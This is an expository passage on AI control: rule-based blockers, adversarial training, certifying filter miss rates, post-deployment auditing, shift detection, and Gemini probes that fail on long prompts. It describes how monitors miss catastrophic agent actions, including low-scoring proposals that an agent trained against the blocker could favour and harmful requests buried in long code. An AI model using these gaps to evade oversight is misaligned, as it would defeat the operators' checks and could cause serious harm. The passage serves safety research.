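For some catastrophes the operator needs neither a mentor nor a learned filter. A payment system can refuse to send any recipient more than $1,000 a day, whatever the agent proposes. Ray proves which policies a program can enforce in this way. The program decides on each action before it takes effect. It must stop every violation, and it must never alter a sequence of actions that obeys the policy. This is possible exactly when two conditions hold:

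- Every violation becomes definite at some point, after which no later action can repair it.
- The program can tell, from the actions so far and the facts available to it, whether the next action would cross that point.

The payment cap meets both conditions. The program keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and blocks any transfer that would push a total above the cap. A policy requiring that a confirmation eventually follow every payment fails the first condition, because the program can't determine whether a confirmation will come when the agent proposes a payment. If it allows the payment, it can't take it back, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that would have complied.

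This theorem involves no probability and no certification set. It covers every possible sequence of proposals, including those of an agent that trains for years against the rule. It assumes that facts such as the date on the clock are correct. A similar-looking rule, against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients, depends on whether a text contains personal information. Only a fallible judge can decide that, and all the earlier problems apply to the judge's miss rate.

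It can therefore be worth recording a fact so that a model doesn't have to judge it. Ray showed judge models two versions of each of 123 tool calls. The action and instruction were the same in both, but the instruction came from the user in one version and from untrusted material returned by a tool in the other. A 7-billion-parameter judge gave the unauthorised version the higher risk score in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half. A 3-billion-parameter judge did so in 56.1%, and a half-billion-parameter judge did no better than chance. Software that records the source of each instruction could tell the two versions apart without a judge, although this becomes harder when an agent acts on a mixture of several sources.

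A rule can also work exactly as written and still not prevent the harm. Under a cap of $1,000 per recipient, an agent can send $50,000 a day to 50 recipients. A cap on the total would stop this, but only if someone thinks to add it. Saunders and colleagues chose to train a blocker because hand-written checks do not scale to complex domains with diverse accidents. Developers also can't always verify rules with a program. Ray proves that if a rule language includes two counters that can go down as well as up, no algorithm can determine for every rule whether it ever forbids anything. An algorithm can do so for a restricted language that still covers payment caps and revoked access.

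Rules such as a cap on total payments can also lower ρ, the term in Christiano's formula for the most damage that one decision can do. If the agent could once have sent $5 million in a single transfer and can now send only $1,000 a day, its payments may have become low-stakes, in which case retraining can deal with shifts in them. Christiano warns that even if every large change had to happen in thousands of small pieces, AI systems could still do great damage if people did not understand the pieces.

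### Searching for failures before they happen

Where nobody can write the rule, developers can look for the blocker's failures and train on them. Christiano's 2016 essay describes the ideal form of this search. An overseer can judge any sequence of observations and actions during training, including invented ones, but cannot review actions in deployment. Before each real task, the developers run the agent in every possible environment. If any run ends in catastrophe, they add it to the training data as a failure and start again. If the agent is a competent learner, the process eventually ends with no catastrophes remaining.

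Nobody can carry out this search in full, because an environment with only 100 yes-or-no events has about 10^30 versions. Christiano therefore suggests adversarial training, in which a second system plays the environment and tries to provoke a catastrophe. Once this adversary has failed a set number of times in a row, the agent moves on to the real task. This replaces the exchangeability assumption with the assumption that if the adversary can't provoke a catastrophe, the world can't either. After 3,000 independent failed attempts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on that adversary's success rate, but the bound doesn't apply to a different adversary. Christiano writes that the approach has serious problems and that he doesn't think it can work on its own.

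In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried adversarial training on a filter much like a blocker. A language model continued short story excerpts, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. They attacked the classifier in three rounds and trained it on the failures they found. First, contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier accepted. Then GPT-3 paraphrased those passages. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements.

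The training made new failures harder to find. With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44.

Ziegler and colleagues saw no change between their original and final classifiers on ordinary data. People labeled 100,033 random passages, and each classifier missed two of the 2,447 that were injurious. Two misses in 2,447 give a 95% upper bound of about 0.26% on the miss rate, which is too loose to show whether the true rate had halved or stayed the same. Ziegler and colleagues note that measuring very reliable classifiers by random sampling is expensive, and they propose measuring the time needed to find a new failure instead.

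That measure depends heavily on who is searching. The contractors' later examples tended to be borderline, such as a passage that only implied an earlier death. When the researchers used the same tool, they found more blatant failures, partly because they searched in different ways. Most of the passages that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones, so these weaknesses were probably there from the start, and three rounds of attacks had not removed them. Doubling the search time also offers limited protection against an agent that tries a million actions a month.

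Redwood Research, which ran the project, later wrote that it had originally aimed for a system that never produced an injurious continuation, as far as it could tell, and that it had not succeeded. The classifier had only 304 million parameters. Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to do substantially better but to leave developers in much the same position, because state-of-the-art models at the time still misunderstood many things that people understand.

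### The error rates that remain

A statistician can reply that all of these alternatives still have error rates. The detector of unfamiliar situations sometimes fails to recognise one, the mentor sometimes gives bad advice, the written rules leave out some catastrophes, and the search for failures misses some failures. Even Christiano's model scores an algorithm by its probability of catastrophic failure. Somebody has to estimate these rates before anyone can decide whether to deploy the agent, and the estimates need assumptions of their own.

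Certifying the detector requires assuming exchangeability again. Developers could test it on 59 unfamiliar situations and, if it recognised all of them, conclude with 95% confidence that it recognises at least 95% of such situations. That conclusion assumes that future unfamiliar situations will resemble the 59 tested. This is harder to defend than the original assumption, because unfamiliar situations are by definition unlike earlier cases.

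A certificate at least lists what would void it. Ray proposes a minimum standard for reports on such filters:

- the language of the rules, and the facts and records that the filter trusts
- the target rates of misses and false blocks
- whether the agent can see that the filter blocked it, with repeated runs to check whether its behaviour changes
- the examples used for calibration, the claim that they are exchangeable with deployment, and the allowance for attacks

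An operator who reads such a report knows that the fourth item may no longer hold once the agent is retrained. The operator has much less to check when told only that skilled testers searched for a month and found nothing.

The sceptics are right that stating an assumption does not make it true. If an agent is training against the blocker, exchangeability is probably false from the start, and a precise figure of 0.1% may give the operator more confidence than a vague warning would. Rules have an advantage because an agent can't get past a payment cap by searching for a way around it. The case for a certificate is stronger for catastrophes that no rule covers, since the operator still needs some estimate of how often the blocker misses them.

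Developers who combine exact rules with the blocker still need to measure the blocker on the catastrophes that the rules don't stop. Suppose the rules stop 80 of the 100 catastrophic proposals that the agent makes each month, and the blocker has to catch the other 20. If its miss rate on those were at most 0.1%, the chance of at least one miss in a year would fall from 70% to 21%. But the certificate covers the mix of proposals from before the rules were added, and only about 600 of its 3,000 examples are of the kinds that the rules don't stop. With no misses among those 600, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 0.5%, and at that rate the chance of a miss in a year is still 70%. The rules have probably made the agent much safer, but the developers cannot show this until they have about 2,400 more examples of the catastrophes that are hardest to specify.

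## What can be observed after deployment

Recalibration and the continual tests that count misses both require knowing about every miss, but in practice the operator may never learn of most of them. A miss is an action that the blocker wrongly allowed, so nothing marks it out from the roughly 990,000 other actions allowed that month. Much of the disagreement over how to handle distribution shift is therefore about whether anyone finds the misses in time.

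### Which actions get a label

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) studies learners that find out the right answer only when they accept an item. The name "apple tasting" comes from a toy problem, described in *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021), in which a worker at a packing plant has to recognise rotten apples by their appearance. The worker finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it, so one who wrongly distrusts spotted apples can keep throwing them away untasted and never learn of the mistake.

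Missing feedback greatly slows learning. Suppose one rule in a known set always classifies the apples correctly. A learner who hears the right answer every time can limit its total mistakes to a fixed number L, which measures how complicated the set of rules is. For apple tasting, *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) proves a limit that grows with the number of apples T, roughly as √(L × T × log T). With L = 10 and a million apples, the limit is about 12,000 mistakes instead of 10, ignoring constants.

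A blocker's operator can get labels from events or from people. Events can label only allowed actions, because blocked actions never run. People can judge a blocked proposal without running it, since an action counts as catastrophic if the overseer would forbid it. With a 1% false-block rate, the blocker in the running example stops about 10,100 actions a month. Reviewing them all at a minute each takes 168 hours, roughly one full-time job. From this review, the operator learns the false-block rate and the scores of the catastrophic proposals that the blocker caught, but cannot find any catastrophic actions that it allowed.

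An allowed action gets a label only if someone audits it or its harm is discovered. A deleted database is obvious the same day, while the theft of customer records may be discovered months later or never. In the earlier shifted case, a new kind of task raises the miss rate to 2.1%, or about two misses a month. If every miss is discovered at once, a betting test that counts misses needs about a month to raise the alarm. If the harm takes six months to discover, the alarm comes after seven months and about 15 misses. If only one miss in ten is ever discovered, the alarm comes after more than ten months and 22 misses.

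Tests that bet on scores are affected much less, because they can use the proposals that the blocker caught. In the earlier example, where a tenth of catastrophic proposals were of a new, low-scoring kind, the test needed about 30 proposals when it had every score. With only the scores of the caught proposals, it needs about 40, which takes twelve days instead of nine. This is a strong reason to test continually on scores, provided the operator pays for the review of blocked actions.

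It only works if the blocker catches some of the new kind. If it misses all of them, the scores of the caught proposals don't change. Catches fall from 100 a month to 90, a drop about as large as the normal month-to-month variation. The blocker is then missing ten catastrophic proposals a month, and neither the scores nor the catch count clearly shows this.

### Auditing a random sample

Random audits can in principle find every kind of miss. In the shifted example, having people audit 1% of the allowed actions would mean checking 9,900 actions a month, about as much work as reviewing the blocked ones. This would find an average of 0.02 misses a month, or one every four years. The betting test would then take nearly nine years to raise the alarm, and by that time the blocker would have missed about 220 catastrophic proposals. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss within a year,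 the operator would have to audit 12% of allowed actions, which is full-time work for twelve people.

A clean audit is weak evidence for the same reason. If a year of auditing at a 1% rate finds no misses, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 25 misses a month, which is 250 times what the certificate allows.

These figures weaken the case for recalibration and for any test that relies on counting misses. They support methods that need no labels after deployment, such as a safety margin or a cap on the agent's policy, and the sceptics' preference for exact rules. Random audits work better against an agent that has found a gap in the blocker and uses it routinely. If the agent got 1,000 catastrophic proposals a month through the same gap, a 1% audit would find about ten of them in the first month, but all 1,000 would already have gone through.

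The operator can also spread the audits unevenly. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) describes a learner that relies on a heuristic and asks an expert only when a classifier predicts that the two would disagree. Nobody would correct the classifier when it wrongly predicted agreement, so the learner uses an apple-tasting algorithm by Helmbold and colleagues to ask the expert about a random selection of the cases it would have skipped. It applies the algorithm separately to each of the heuristic's actions, because some are far more common than others, and asks the expert more often where the imbalance is large. A blocker's operator could likewise set a separate audit rate for each tool, with a rate above 1% for a dangerous tool that is rarely used.

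### Auditing by score

Auditors can save effort by checking the allowed actions with the highest scores. If 80% of the misses are among the top-scoring 1% of allowed actions, checking that 1% finds 1.7 misses a month, 80 times as many as a random audit of the same size. These misses are borderline cases, and new tasks that resemble old ones may well produce them.

But auditing by score uses the classifier under test to select which proposals are audited. A catastrophic proposal that scores as low as ordinary harmless actions will almost never be in the sample. Training that rewards an agent when the blocker misses a catastrophic proposal can push the agent towards such proposals.

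The operator could use half the audit budget to check the actions with the highest scores and half to check a random sample of the rest. Because the random sample covers only one in 200 of those remaining actions, an unbiased estimate of total misses has to count each miss found there as about 200. The estimate would be near the number of borderline misses in most months, but would jump by about 200 in the rare month when the random sample included a miss. An operator who looked only at the borderline misses might conclude that the blocker's errors were few and mild.

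### A few true labels and many predicted ones

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, supplement scarce human labels with the guesses of a second model. In its simplest form, their estimate of the error rate at each step is

average predicted error on unlabelled cases + average of (true error − predicted error) on labelled cases

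The second term corrects the second model's bias. If that model's estimate of the error rate is 3% on the unlabelled cases and 2 points too low on the labelled ones, the corrected estimate is 5%. The corrected estimate is right on average however bad the second model is, and a better model only makes it less noisy. Zhang and colleagues then use these estimates in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test.

The method requires no assumptions about the second model under shift, but it needs fresh true labels at every step, drawn from the same distribution as the unlabelled cases. An operator who has labels only for blocked actions does not meet this condition, so the labels have to come from random audits.

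In the experiments, each step supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. On photographs with increasing noise, the true error rate passed the limit at step 600. The method raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for the version that used only true labels. When a language model answered questions, its error rate passed the limit at step 280. The method raised the alarm at about step 500, and the labels-only version at about step 530. With GPT-4.1 as a stronger second model, the method raised the alarm at about step 450. The default setting allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for an alarm that might shut down an agent.

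The benefit almost disappears when errors are as rare as a blocker's misses. Suppose a second model flags 90% of the misses in the shifted example but also flags one in 1,000 harmless actions. It then flags about 500 harmless actions for every miss. Even with the best weighting, its predictions reduce the variance of the estimated miss frequency by only about 0.2%.

The same model would be far more useful for choosing which actions to audit. It would flag about 1,000 allowed actions a month, which people could check in about 17 hours, finding 1.9 of the 2.1 misses. But to know whether the model still recognised 90% of misses after a shift, the operator would again need a random audit of the actions it did not flag. If the model is fast enough, the operator should run it before each action as part of the blocker. It would then prevent the misses it recognised instead of reporting them, but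 the operator would again have no independent check on the remaining misses.

### Alarms without any labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, do without true labels in deployment altogether. They train an error estimator, a second model that predicts how wrong the first one will be on each case. Labelled data from before deployment then serve to set a threshold above which the estimator flags a case as a likely large error. The argument from flags to errors has three steps:

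1. The share of cases with large errors is at least the share that the estimator flags correctly.
2. The share flagged correctly is the total share flagged minus the share flagged wrongly.
3. If wrong flags are no more common than before deployment, the share of large errors is at least the share flagged now minus the share flagged wrongly then.

Suppose the estimator wrongly flagged 1% of cases before deployment and now flags 12% of cases. If the assumption in step 3 holds, at least 11% of cases now have large errors. Amoukou and colleagues do not claim that the assumption always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic settings.

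The assumption limits false alarms, but the argument does not guarantee an alarm when errors rise, because the estimator may fail to flag the new ones. In tests with thousands of artificial shifts in four tables of data, the method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. The researchers also trained models on 2014 US census data from one state to predict who earned more than $50,000, and tested them on other states and years. The method detected only 48% of the harmful shifts between states and years, although 2% of its alarms were false.

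A blocker's developers would have trouble training such an estimator. In the running example, the blocker stopped all 3,000 certification examples, so the estimator has no misses to learn from. The developers could create some by raising the threshold, but those would be the borderline cases that auditing by score already finds.

Later work has made the limits clearer. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends label-free alarms to models that adapt while in use. When Zhang and colleagues ran it on their noisy photographs, it raised no alarm during the whole test. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proves that its own test has low power for one class of harmful shifts. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which covers models that make predictions from tables, combines a signal of shift with an estimate of harm based on the model's confidence. A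 low estimate may mean that there is no harm, or that the model's confidence has become badly miscalibrated. The paper also states that no absolute limit on false alarms is possible once the distribution has shifted.

An alarm from one of these monitors is therefore a good reason to collect labels, and it helps people decide when to recertify. The absence of an alarm is almost no evidence that the old certificate still holds.

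### Drift alarms on safety classifiers

Most of these experiments used photographs or tables. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested monitors on four classifiers that screen prompts for language models. These classifiers are much closer to blockers. Two have 86 million parameters each, and the other two, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, have 8 billion and 9 billion.

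The main monitor uses only the classifier's scores. It compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference set and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ by more than a threshold. Each test stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 prompts from one of five altered collections, such as paraphrased harmful prompts or prompts that mixed languages. Four classifiers, five collections, two window sizes and 20 repetitions gave 800 test runs.

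To pass in a cell, the monitor had to raise an alarm after the change and none on a matching stream without a change. It passed in 86.8% of cells, and all the failures were false alarms, either before the change or on the matching stream. With a window of 100, the alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the change. The averages ranged from about 24 prompts for one of the small classifiers to 94 for Llama Guard on mixed-language prompts.

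Leong cautions that the scores would have changed even if every classifier had worked perfectly, because the streams went from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. The monitor detected a constructed change in scores, but the study did not measure whether it could detect a loss of accuracy.

The change was also far larger than an operator could expect. In a simulation where only part of the traffic was altered, the same monitor needed 20% of the traffic to be altered to detect the change in at least 80% of streams. Two methods that accumulate small deviations over time needed only 4%, but took more than 900 prompts. In the running example, the new kind of catastrophic proposal makes up 0.001% of the agent's actions, which is 4,000 times smaller than 4%. A monitor on all the agent's traffic would have no realistic chance of detecting it.

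Such a monitor also reacts to variety in harmless traffic. When Leong replaced the uniform reference prompts with a mixture of harmless prompts that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false-alarm rate for one of the small classifiers rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on representative traffic lowered it to 2.6%. In two runs of the same experiment with one of the more sensitive methods, the false-alarm rate rose to 100% in one run and barely changed in the other. Leong did not establish why.

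The study's most damaging result is that reweighting failed without any error message for three of the four safety classifiers. After an alarm, the system reweighted the old examples by likelihood ratios that it estimated with a simple classifier, much as Tibshirani and colleagues did. The prompts' internal representations had hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the simple classifier could separate old examples from new ones perfectly. Every old example then got the same minimum weight, which is equivalent to no reweighting. The effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which would normally look like a healthy result.

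On one collection, compressing the representations to 32 dimensions raised the share of Llama Guard's prediction sets that contained the true label from 56% to 89%, close to the 90% target. Leong tested this on that collection only, and the labels had changed along with the prompts, so the test did not isolate covariate shift. The collapse is still a serious warning for operators who have to estimate the ratio from text, but it does not affect developers who can compute the ratio from the agent's old and new policies, as the cap by Prinster and colleagues requires.

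Empty replies are an easy failure to observe. Leong asked three reasoning models to rate 100 prompts for safety and limited each reply to 16 tokens. The models used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned no scores. With a 500-token limit, they returned scores for at least 99 of the prompts. A blocker that treated an empty reply as "safe" would let everything through, but its operator could detect this on the first day by counting empty replies.

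The paper has one author. Its current version lists nineteen corrections to the previous one, some of which withdraw earlier findings, but the main detection figures barely changed.

### Misses in very long prompts at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind encountered a large distribution shift while preparing filters for its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes small classifiers, called probes, that read a language model's internal activations to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a separate language model.

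The team trained most of its probes on short prompts because long ones were expensive to process. It then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, made by placing harmful requests or ordinary coding questions among large amounts of code. This table compares some of the results, with false alarms measured on ordinary traffic:

| Classifier | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Misses, short prompts | Misses, long prompts |
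|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, asked to judge | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% |
| Probe with a new design | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |

On long prompts, the first three classifiers raised fewer false alarms, but their miss rates rose to between 55% and 99%. An operator who judged these classifiers by users' complaints would have thought they were improving. The averaged probe failed because a short harmful request barely changes an average over a million tokens. The new design instead uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens.

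These results support certifying again for each new kind of input. No useful safety margin would have covered a rise of 78 to 85 percentage points in the miss rate. The team found the problem because it had thought of long prompts and built labelled examples of them. Training directly on long prompts fixed most of the problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. No single classifier was best on every kind of shift.

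Filters for production use are also still far from the 0.1% in the running example. Even the new design missed 8.6% of short attacks. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds that weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses, because real attacks are very rare and they wanted to flag almost no innocent users. That may be reasonable for a misuse filter, where one missed request is seldom a disaster in itself, but a catastrophe blocker needs roughly the opposite weighting.

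Pairing a probe with a larger model gave a lower error rate than either classifier alone, although the error estimates had wide uncertainty. The probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the agent in the running example, the larger model would judge 80,000 actions a month, far more than people could review. It would never receive an action that the probe scored as clearly safe, so if the averaged probe screened the actions first, a harmful request buried in a million tokens of code could get through without a second check.
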